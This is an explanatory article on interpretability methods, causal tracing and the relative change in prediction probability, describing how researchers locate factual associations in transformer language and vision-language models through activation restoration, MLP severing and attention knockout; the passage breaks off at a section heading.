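# Causal tracing and relative change in prediction probability: locating knowledge in language models and vision-language models

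## How does a transformer turn words and images into an answer, and where can one intervene?

Causal tracing and the relative change in prediction probability are two ways to find which internal parts of an AI model a particular answer depends on. In causal tracing, an experimenter damages part of the model's input, restores chosen internal values to what they were before the damage, and records which of them bring back the right answer. The relative change in prediction probability measures the result of the reverse kind of test, in which the experimenter leaves the input alone, blocks a connection inside the model, and records the percentage by which the answer's probability falls. Researchers developed both kinds of test on language models, which take text and predict the next word, and later applied them to vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text.

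One reason to locate knowledge in a model is to correct its errors. If a model places a building in the wrong city, someone who knew where it stores that association might correct it without retraining the whole model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing and attempted such edits. Causal tracing and editing both act on specific parts of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

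### From a sentence to a probability

One of Meng and colleagues' prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which they expect the model to complete with "Seattle". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has six tokens if each word counts as one. The model then uses a table learned in training to look up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. GPT models also use a second vector to mark the token's place in the sentence.

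It helps to picture what follows as a grid, with one column for each of the six positions and one row for each layer of the model. Each cell holds a hidden state, the vector for one position after one layer. A model with 48 layers would produce 6 × 48 = 288 of them for this prompt. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the model computes every hidden state by adding two things to the one directly below it:

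hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l)

Here *i* is the position, *l* is the layer, *a* is the output of the layer's attention module and *m* is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention works across columns. For a given position, each of a layer's attention heads computes a score for every position it can attend to and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by learned matrices and sums the results in proportion to the weights. The MLP works within a single column. It multiplies that position's vector by one learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix.

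So only attention moves information between positions. The MLP at "downtown" transforms information that is already there. The last position starts as just the embedding of "downtown". For the model to predict "Seattle" there, attention has to bring in information from "Space" and "Needle" at some layer, either directly or through a position in between that picked it up earlier.

Models of this kind, called decoders, also restrict each position to attending to itself and earlier positions. A causal mask sets the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The hidden states at "Needle" are therefore identical whether the sentence continues "is in downtown" or "was designed by", so what the model retrieves about the building at that position cannot depend on the question that follows.

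After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state at the last position into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In both methods, the experimenter tracks the probability of "Seattle".

Because the update equation works by addition, each column is a running total to which every layer contributes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that the final score of a word splits exactly into a sum of contributions from the attention heads, the MLPs and the original embedding. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts in transformers, the field has converged on this picture, usually called the "residual stream". An experimenter can therefore overwrite a single cell and let the model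 continue its computation. Everything above that cell in its column then builds on the new value, and so does every later column that attends to it in a higher layer.

### Adding an image

To give an image to a transformer, one usually cuts it into squares. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) divided each image into square patches, flattened each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplied that list by a learned matrix and fed the resulting vectors to a transformer as if they were tokens. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels wide, has HW/P² patches. This vision encoder has no causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other, and the vector for a patch of sky may also carry information about the tower beside it.

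The encoder's output then enters the language model. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) sorts vision-language models into two families by how this happens.

In the projection family, a small trained module converts the image encoder's vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as word embeddings. The language model processes them in one sequence with the text. The standard example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). They connected a pretrained image encoder (CLIP) to a pretrained language model (Vicuna) with a single matrix. They first trained only that matrix, on about 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the matrix and the language model together. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the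 successor, LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer MLP and raised the image size to 336 × 336 pixels. With patches 14 pixels wide, each image becomes 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens, the number that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives for LLaVA. A short question about the picture adds perhaps ten text tokens.

The design still works at a much larger scale. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a projector of 50 million parameters to connect an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model of 743 billion parameters whose weights they left unchanged. Their measurements also show that visual tokens enter the model in a different form from words. At the input, the average visual token and the average text token point in almost unrelated directions (a cosine similarity of 0.02,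 where 1 would mean the same direction). The similarity rises to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77.

The other family uses cross-attention, in which text positions attend to image vectors that sit outside the text sequence. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) inserts new cross-attention layers between the existing layers of a language model. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, which doesn't use patches in the same way, and a further module compresses the encoder's output to 64 vectors per image. A learned gate multiplies what each new layer adds. The gate starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original language model. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) puts a cross-attention layer inside every block of the text model, between the ordinary attention and the MLP.

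The two families differ in which hidden states one can intervene on. In LLaVA, the image has its own 576 columns in the grid, and one can overwrite the hidden state in any of them after any layer. In Flamingo and BLIP, the language model's grid has only text columns, which receive image information through cross-attention.

In the projection family, the causal mask prevents visual tokens that come before the question from attending to it. Their hidden states depend only on the image and any text before it, so they are the same whether the user goes on to ask about the dog or the door. The model can pick out what is relevant to the question only at the text positions, when these attend back to the image. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) wanted to block visual positions in video models from attending to the text, but with the video first there was no such attention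 to block. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL, they moved the text in front of the video. They had to leave out the other, LLaVA-OneVision, because its prompt template puts the video back at the front.

Not all vision-language models work this way. When Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA, they randomly placed the image before or after the first question. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a model with no causal mask over the image and the prompt, so image tokens can attend to the question from the first layer on. This version performed clearly better than versions with the mask. Findings about what LLaVA's visual tokens contain may not hold for such a model.

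### What "locating" can mean

Basu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?" The photograph shows which building it is, but the model has to know from its training that the building is in Seattle. The question of where the knowledge lies is therefore ambiguous, and the literature uses "locate" to mean at least three different things.

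A model can store knowledge in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject. They treated the second matrix of an MLP as a kind of lookup table, in which a vector for "Space Needle" is the key and a vector for its properties is the value. To test this, they changed the matrix so that the model would associate the Space Needle with Paris.

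Knowledge can also be present in the hidden states, which exist only while the model processes a particular input. The claim that information about Seattle is available at the "Needle" position halfway up the grid is about these states. Causal tracing also acts on hidden states, so a claim about the weights needs further evidence. This is why Meng and colleagues ran separate editing experiments.

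The remaining sense is the route, meaning the positions and layers through which information travels to the answer. Information from the photograph could go straight from the visual tokens to the last position, or it could go first to the words "this building" and from there to the last position. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studies routes, and many of its questions have little to do with stored facts. For example, the answer to "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" is only in the picture, so no MLP stores it, but one can still trace how it gets from the image to the output.

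### Why looking is not enough

The easiest way to locate information in a model is to read it from a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden state, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final matrix directly to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, and shows which words score highest.

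The layer at which a concept seems to appear depends on the method used to read the hidden states. Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 a picture of a dog on grass and asked at which layer the patches showing the dog begin to read as "dog" rather than "grass". With the logit lens, this happens only in the middle layers. With a Jacobian lens, which accounts for the remaining layers by estimating how a small change in the hidden state would alter the final score of each word, it happens from layer 12. A probe on the projector's output, before any processing by the language model, already separated object from background with a score of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The same hidden states can therefore support different conclusions about where the dog is recognised, and Lee and colleagues favour the interpretation that the concept is already present in the projector's output.

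Even a perfect reading of a hidden state would not show which information the model uses, because the state can contain information that the rest of the model ignores. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that for the short prompt "The Colosseum is in", a model's internal values contain the information that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that this is a factual statement about a location. A probe might recover all of this. But Ferrando and colleagues note that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between hidden states and labels, and gives no evidence that the model uses the information for its prediction. Attention weights have a similar weakness, since a large weight on a very short vector has very little effect on the attention output.

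Even when a vision-language model answers a question correctly, it may be relying on regularities in the text and barely using the image, as Testa and colleagues observe. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, Lee and colleagues' version of GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with the images. Without them it still scored 42.3%, well above the 12.2% expected from guessing.

So researchers intervene by changing something inside the model and checking whether the answer changes. One general technique, activation patching, copies internal values from one run of the model into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrite, say, one MLP's output with the saved one. If the score of "Paris" rises relative to "Rome", the saved output carried information about the landmark and later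 parts of the model used it. The language of the sentence cannot explain the shift, because both prompts are in English. Copying values from an intact run into a damaged one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying values from the damaged run into the intact one tests whether the intact values are necessary to keep the answer, and neither result implies the other.

In this grid, one can alter the embeddings at the bottom, overwrite a hidden state, or replace only what attention or the MLP adds at one cell. Attention knockout instead stops one set of positions from attending to another, without directly changing any cell. Unlike these interventions, editing the weights affects every later input, not just the run under study.

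Causal tracing combines the first two of these and yields two quantities. The total effect is how much the probability of the right answer falls when the experimenter damages the input. The indirect effect of a hidden state is how much of that probability returns when the experimenter restores only that state and leaves the input damaged. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.70 on the intact prompt and 0.10 after damage to "Space Needle", and restoring one hidden state raises it to 0.40. The total effect is 0.60 and the indirect effect is 0.30. The term comes from the statistics of causation, where an indirect effect is the part of a cause's influence that passes through a chosen intermediate step.

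Indirect effects of different states need not add up to the total effect. If the same information passes through one cell and then through the cell above it, restoring either may bring back the same 0.30. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a restored state contains the results of all the undamaged computation that led up to it. A large indirect effect at some layer therefore does not mean that the model retrieved the fact there. It may have done so several layers earlier.

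## How does causal tracing locate a fact in a language model?

Causal tracing adapts causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the ways a cause produces its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with an example from Judea Pearl (2001). A drug treats a disease, but a side effect leads some patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator.

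A clinical trial that gives the drug to some patients and not to others measures only the total effect. To isolate the indirect effect, researchers would need to know how patients would fare without the drug but with the aspirin it makes them take. They have to estimate this, because the same person cannot both take the drug and not take it. In a language model, they can measure the indirect effect by running the same sentence again and changing a single internal value.

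Vig and colleagues used this idea to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. They treated attention heads and individual neurons (single entries of a hidden state) as mediators. In their worked example, the prompt is "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio:

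total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

This measure has the same form as the relative change in prediction probability, (new − old) / old, but it applies to a ratio of two probabilities. The indirect effect of a neuron is the same proportional change when the word stays "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it has when the prompt contains "man". The direct effect is the change when the word becomes "man" but the neuron keeps the value it had with "nurse".

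A few components accounted for most of the effect. On sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changing only 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as large an effect as changing all of them. The first six heads that the search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. The bias came from training, since the average total effect on the sentences about professions was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a version with random weights.

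### The three runs

Meng and colleagues turned this into a method for facts. They replaced the swapped word with random noise, and they measured plain differences in probability instead of proportional changes in a ratio. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure is as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt. The experimenter saves every hidden state and records the probability of "Seattle", P[o], where *o* is the right answer.
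2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds noise to the embeddings of all the tokens that name the subject, here "The Space Needle". The noise comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text. The embeddings of "is in downtown" stay intact. The probability of "Seattle" falls to P*[o].
3. In the restored run, the experimenter uses the same noisy embeddings but overwrites one hidden state, at position *i* and layer *l*, with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual, and the experimenter records the probability again.

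The two quantities are then:

total effect = P[o] − P*[o]

indirect effect of hᵢ(l) = P*[o], with hᵢ(l) restored − P*[o]

The experimenter repeats the third step for every position and layer, which takes 288 restored runs for this prompt. Because a single sample of noise could be unusual, Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples for each prompt. The resulting map of the grid shows how much of the answer's probability each hidden state restores on its own.

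The model computes its prediction from the last hidden state at the last position, so restoring that state always brings back the full original probability. Cells of the map further from the output are more informative, because restoring a state there can raise the probability only if later layers use it.

Vig and colleagues put a value from an altered sentence into an intact one, while Meng and colleagues do the reverse. A large indirect effect in causal tracing therefore means that restoring a state is enough to bring back part of the answer, not that the state is necessary.

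### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran the experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They needed facts the model already predicts correctly, since otherwise there would be no correct answer to restore. They had the model continue prompts from CounterFact, their own dataset of factual statements, and kept the texts in which it generated the correct object before any other capitalised word. They then sampled 1,000 of these texts.

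Even on these facts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of only 27.0% in the clean run. This fell to 8.47% in the corrupted run, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of the lost probability came back when clean states were restored in the most important places.

| What the experimenter restores | Where | Average gain in probability (points) |
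|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last position, around layer 32 | about 8 |

The main discovery is in the first row. Restoring a single vector, a third of the way up the network and several words before the answer, recovers 47% of the lost probability (the indirect effect divided by the total effect, or 8.7 / 18.6). The exact figure is a little uncertain because, according to the paper's appendix, restoring this state raises the probability to 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. The best layer also varies between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the probability rose to 19.5% on average, a gain of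 11 points.

The other rows separate the contributions of MLPs and attention. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP or attention module, the effect was generally negligible, so they restored a window of ten layers, from four below the chosen layer to five above it. The 6.6 and 1.6 points are for whole windows, so they can show that MLPs matter more than attention at this position, but they can't identify a particular MLP. They also aren't directly comparable with the 8.7 points for a hidden state, which contains everything the layers below have added.

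Meng and colleagues call the region at the last subject token the early site, and the region in the upper layers at the last position the late site. The late site is unsurprising because the model has to produce its answer there. The researchers had not expected the early site, which suggests that the model has already computed some information about the Space Needle by the time it finishes processing the name.

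### What the MLPs do at the early site

A large indirect effect at layer 15 could have two explanations. The hidden state might already contain the relevant information about the building, or it might contain only a clean version of the name, which the MLPs in later layers still have to process. To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues severed the MLPs.

Suppose the experimenter restores the hidden state at "Needle" after layer 5. Normally, the MLPs in later layers at "Needle" receive this cleaner input and produce cleaner outputs. In the severed version, the experimenter forces them to repeat their outputs from the corrupted run. The restored state can then influence the answer only through other paths, such as attention. If its effect disappears, the state was useful only because later MLPs processed it.

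When Meng and colleagues severed the MLPs, restored states in the lowest layers lost their effect, but those in higher layers had nearly the same effect as before. The MLP computation that matters therefore seems to happen in the layers between. They saw no such transition when they severed the attention modules instead.

From this, Meng and colleagues derived the localized factual association hypothesis, which holds that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject. The outputs of several such MLPs add up at the subject's last token, and attention in the upper layers then copies the result to the last position in the sentence. They also proposed that the order of the middle layers has no special importance, so any of their MLPs could store any fact equally well.

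I would separate two claims here.

The experiments give good evidence that MLPs at the subject's last token turn the name into information that later layers depend on. They give much less evidence that any middle MLP could store any fact, because the ten-layer windows obscure differences between individual MLPs. To test whether the weights store the association, Meng and colleagues edited a single MLP with a method called ROME.

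### Exceptions within the same experiment

The early site appears in an average over 1,000 prompts, and some individual prompts don't fit it. For the developer of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", and the last words hardly matter. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the prediction depends on "Mitsubishi" but not "Electric". These exceptions make sense if the model retrieves information as soon as it has processed enough of the name.

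Other cases cast more doubt on whether the model is recalling a fact. When the prompt asks where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame", so the model may be inferring from the French title that the place is in France. In another prompt, about a musician, no group of MLPs within the name has a decisive effect, and the model seems to guess "piano" mainly from the word "performing". Meng and colleagues selected prompts that the model answered correctly, which can include correct guesses as well as recalled facts. When the model is guessing, causal tracing shows what the guess depends on.

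### The same test on other models

GPT-2 XL is now a small and old model, so its layer numbers matter less than whether other models also have an early site where MLPs dominate. Meng and colleagues found one in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers mattered more there than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that these models have fewer layers and so must gather the words of a name more quickly.

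In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts for each. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring the early MLPs at the last subject token had a large effect, as expected. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models store facts more in attention than in MLPs.

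Their own severing experiment complicates this. They severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how far the indirect effect fell. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it fell by 84% when they severed MLPs and by 8% when they severed attention. In the DeepSeek model, severing attention made no difference. By this test, the Qwen-based models look much like LLaMA-3.2-1B, where the indirect effect fell by 89% with MLPs severed and by 11% with attention severed.

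Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention, because information can bypass a severed attention module. They therefore intervened more drastically, setting the output of attention or the MLPs to zero at the last subject token, across five layers at a time. They then measured what share of the model's 50 top-ranked words resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the two Qwen-based models, this share dropped substantially when they zeroed attention in early layers.

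But this result doesn't show that attention stores the facts. The token "Needle" can only receive information about "Space" through attention. If an experimenter blocks attention in the first layers, the MLPs at "Needle" never receive the full name, so they couldn't retrieve facts about the building even if they stored them. This would also explain why severing attention had so little effect. The restored state in that test may already contain the full name, in which case the model wouldn't need attention to assemble it.

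The results don't consistently follow model family either. Blocking early attention also caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The number of layers doesn't explain the differences, since some shallower models, such as GPT-2 small, showed no clear early attention effect.

A later study suggests a smaller difference. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Qwen2.5-7B and found that the early MLPs remained the main site, while early attention made a secondary contribution. Together, the two studies suggest that early attention matters more in Qwen models, but the evidence that it replaces the MLPs is weak.

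### Models that read in both directions

Park and Jo mainly studied a different type of language model, the masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. To write an answer, it starts with a row of mask tokens and replaces them over several steps. It has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole text from the first layer.

A masked diffusion model is a useful test of why the early site is at the subject's last token. In an ordinary decoder, this might be only because that token is the first position where the whole name is available. In a masked diffusion model, the first token of the name can attend to the rest of it, so that reason doesn't apply.

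Park and Jo traced two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and compared them with LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They added the usual noise to the subject, placed eight mask tokens after the prompt, and measured the probability of the right answer at the first mask token. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs. Dream might have inherited the early site from Qwen2.5, because its developers started from that model's weights. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so the causal mask cannot fully explain the early site.

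But the effect was much weaker in the diffusion models. For the third of facts on which each model was most confident, the peak recovery rate was 86% in LLaMA compared with 31% in LLaDA, and 77% in Qwen compared with 53% in Dream. Differences in confidence don't explain the gap, because when Park and Jo compared facts to which both models of a pair gave similar probabilities, the diffusion model had the lower peak at every level of confidence. They conclude that diffusion models spread the recall of a fact over more layers and positions.

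Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) show in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that the same site can also work differently. They traced LLaDA-8B too, but replaced the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise, since such tokens appear regularly in the model's training. Attention in the first layer had a clear effect, with a recovery rate of 0.24. They then restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in that layer. 84% of the effect remained when these tokens could attend only to the words expressing the relation, such as "is located in", compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another.

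In LLaDA, the first layer adds the question to the subject, and the MLPs then look up the combination. A decoder's causal mask prevents this when the question comes after the subject. Causal tracing places both lookups in the early MLPs at the subject, but the one Meng and colleagues hypothesized depends only on the subject, while the one Guo and colleagues found also depends on the wording of the question.

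Changing the type of input can weaken the pattern even within one model. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of the language model Llama 2 that also accepts speech, which it represents as sound tokens. With written prompts, the researchers found nearly the same causal traces as in the text-only model. They then had a speech synthesiser read the prompts aloud, identified the sound tokens for the subject, and added noise to those. The indirect effects became far smaller and more diffuse, with only a faint trace left around the subject. They could not determine whether the model recalls spoken facts differently or whether the conversion to sound tokens loses too much information.

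### One component or many

All these experiments restore either a single state or a window of neighbouring layers, and this choice can greatly affect the results. With windows of ten layers, Guo and colleagues saw two peaks in LLaDA, one in layers 0 to 8 and another in layers 18 to 25. When they tested one layer at a time, the second peak disappeared, leaving only effects of about 0.03 or less per MLP. They conclude that the second peak is the sum of many small, redundant contributions and that no second lookup happens in those layers.

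The early MLPs also had small individual effects, but their combined effect was much larger than the sum. Eight MLPs with an effect of 0.03 each would add up to 0.24, whereas restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together gave 0.78. Restoring the attention of layer 0 as well raised this to 0.94, almost full recovery. Someone who tested only single layers would have concluded that these MLPs hardly matter.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the effect of restoring such a layer comes from one expert. At the last position, they measured how much restoration favoured the right answer over a particular wrong one.

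In Qwen3-30B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the layer's average recovery. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact did not help, so the effect was specific to the fact. But restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's top choice. In Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected did worse than the other active one, though the pair the router had chosen did better than other pairs. Two models can therefore give similar results for a whole layer but differ in whether a single expert accounts for much of the effect.

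Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search directly for groups of components that have a large effect together. In GPT-2 small, they found pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers whose joint effect on gender bias differed markedly from the sum of their separate effects. Vig and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of all heads together was within about 11% of the sum of their separate effects. Both findings can be true if the interactions between pairs largely cancel out.

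Yan and colleagues count 24,576 neurons in GPT-2 medium, which form far too many possible groups to test each one. They instead assign each component a number between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves its value alone and 1 replaces it with the value from the other run. They adjust all these numbers at once by gradient descent, with a growing penalty that pushes most of them to 0 and the rest to 1. For attention heads in GPT-2 medium, this took under two minutes on one dataset, while adding the best head one at a time took almost six hours and gave only slightly better results.

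For facts, Yan and colleagues reverse Meng and colleagues' procedure. They put corrupted values into the clean run and look for the group of neurons that most lowers the probability of the right answer. This tests what the model needs rather than what is enough to restore the answer. On 200 CounterFact prompts, their groups had a larger effect than groups of the neurons with the largest individual effects. In their experiment on gender bias in GPT-2 medium, searching for a group selected more neurons in the first layer, while ranking neurons individually favoured later layers.

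A group of neurons with a very large effect is not necessarily one that the model normally uses. In GPT-2 medium, Vig and colleagues measured an average total effect of 116 when they changed the profession to "man" or "woman". On the same dataset, Yan and colleagues found a group of at most 5% of the neurons with an effect of about 68 million. Changing these neurons had a far larger effect than changing the word, which suggests that the search had put the model into a state that none of these sentences would produce. This problem is harder to detect with the score for facts, because the probability of the right answer can't fall below zero.

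## What does the relative change in prediction probability measure?

The relative change in prediction probability expresses, as a percentage, how much the probability of an answer changes when an experimenter intervenes inside a model that is processing an intact input. Zhang and colleagues give the formula below, where p₁ is the probability of the model's answer in the intact run and p₂ is the probability of the same answer after the intervention:

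relative change = 100 × (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.70 after "The Space Needle is in downtown". An experimenter blocks a connection inside the model, and the probability falls to 0.28. The relative change is 100 × (0.28 − 0.70) / 0.70 = −60%. A relative change of −100% means the probability fell to zero. The change is positive if the blocked connection had been making the answer less likely.

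A fall from 0.010 to 0.004 also scores −60%, although the probability drops by 0.6 percentage points instead of 42. The score also doesn't show whether the model's answer changed. At 0.28, "Seattle" might still be the most likely word, or another city might now be more likely.

### One score, many interventions

The formula doesn't refer to attention or blocking, so it can be used with any intervention. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022), researchers set parts of the MLP outputs to zero while a model completed memorised idioms. The probability of the expected word fell by up to 50% when they did this in the first nine layers, and by up to 33% in just three of the higher layers. In layers 11 to 24, however, the expected word remained the model's top prediction.

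*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026), a method for showing which parts of an image a word depends on, also blocks connections but measures the drop in the logarithm of the word's probability. For a single word, this gives the same information as the relative change, since a drop of *d* in the natural logarithm equals a relative change of 100 × (e^(−d) − 1) percent. For example, a drop of 0.5 is a relative change of −39%.

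*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a similar score, the relative change in log-probability. The study notes that the same absolute change in log-probability gives a larger percentage for a more confident model. If a word's log-probability falls by 0.2, its probability falls by 18% wherever it started, but the relative change in log-probability is −200% from a starting value of −0.1 (a probability of 0.90) and only −10% from −2 (a probability of 0.14). Percentages from the two scores are therefore not comparable.

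### Attention knockout, step by step

The relative change in probability became a standard score through its use with attention knockout. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced this combination to study how models recall facts. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking a connection that carries information needed for the answer should make that answer less likely.

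Before the softmax, each attention head adds the causal mask to its scores. The mask entry for a pair of positions is 0 if the reading position may attend to the read position and minus infinity otherwise, and knockout sets more of these entries to minus infinity. For the Space Needle prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the intact prompt, note the model's answer and record its probability, p₁.
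2. Choose the reading position, here the last one ("downtown"), and the read positions, here "The Space Needle".
3. Choose a layer and a window of layers around it.
4. Run the same prompt again. In every layer of the window and in every attention head, set the mask entries for these pairs of positions to minus infinity. The model computes everything else as usual.
5. Record the new probability of the same answer, p₂, and compute the relative change.
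6. Move the window up by one layer and repeat.

The result is a curve with one point per layer, and a dip marks the layers where the connection matters. The names for the two ends of the connection differ between papers. Geva and colleagues call the reading position the "source", while Zhang and colleagues call it the "target".

A window is necessary because information can get around a single blocked layer, which is the reason given in *VLA-Trace* (2026), a paper that applies knockout to models that control robots. But a window doesn't block every path. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may already have crossed in an earlier layer. It could also travel from "Needle" to "is" and from there to "downtown", even if the direct connection is blocked in every layer. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the information at "Needle".

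### The remaining positions gain weight

Knockout also changes how much the reading position takes from positions that the experimenter did not block. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum. A score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero, but the remaining weights must still add up to one.

Suppose a head at the last position gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the experimenter blocks the first. The other two weights add up to only 0.5, so the softmax scales them up:

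(0.5, 0.3, 0.2) → (0, 0.3 / 0.5, 0.2 / 0.5) = (0, 0.6, 0.4)

Blocking attention to a position divides each remaining attention weight by one minus the total blocked weight, as Wahba and colleagues derive. Blocking half of the attention doubles the other weights, and blocking 90% makes them ten times larger. The fall in probability therefore reflects both the loss of the blocked position's contribution and the amplification of the others.

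Value zeroing, an alternative introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), avoids the amplification. It replaces the vector that the head would take from the read position with zeros but leaves the attention weights alone. In the example, the other two positions would keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Geva and colleagues describe value zeroing as having the same blocking effect as knockout. This is true for the blocked position, but knockout also amplifies the weights of the other positions.

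The difference can be large. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) applied both methods to the token that marks the start of the input in a robot-control model. Blocking the token before the softmax changed the output of the attention modules by 5.67 on average, compared with 2.96 for value zeroing. Yet in all 15 starting situations, blocking changed the robot's final action less than value zeroing did. So the redistribution of attention matters, but the size of its effect within one layer does not reliably predict its effect on the model's final output.

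### First the question, then the subject

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, which Meng and colleagues had also traced, and the 28-layer GPT-J. They tested each model on CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They used windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J.

Blocking the last position from reading the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest falls in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from reading the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, in earlier layers. For "Beats Music is owned by", the last position would therefore receive information about ownership first and information about Beats Music later. The subject's effect appeared in the same layers whether the subject came first in the prompt or later, so word order alone doesn't explain this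 sequence.

To narrow down which part of the subject matters, Geva and colleagues also blocked all of the subject's tokens except one. The prediction usually survived if the last token was the one left readable, but otherwise its probability typically fell by 50–100%. Meng and colleagues had found the early site at this same position.

Part of the 60% fall has little to do with the subject. Blocking the first position of a prompt substantially reduces the answer's probability whichever token is there, and in many of these prompts the subject comes first. Geva and colleagues attribute this effect to a bias in GPT-like models towards the first position. Renormalisation may also contribute, because blocking a position that receives much of the attention greatly increases the attention to the others. When they left the first position unblocked, the largest fall for the subject was 40%, and the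 two stages were still visible.

They also remained visible with windows of different sizes, except that blocking the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no noticeable effect. This suggests that information from these words reaches the last position over several layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports a similar experiment on prompts in English and other languages, with windows of six layers. Blocking the subject and relation words caused large falls in layers 10 to 20, both for English prompts and for those in other languages.

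### Correct answers that the model did not recall

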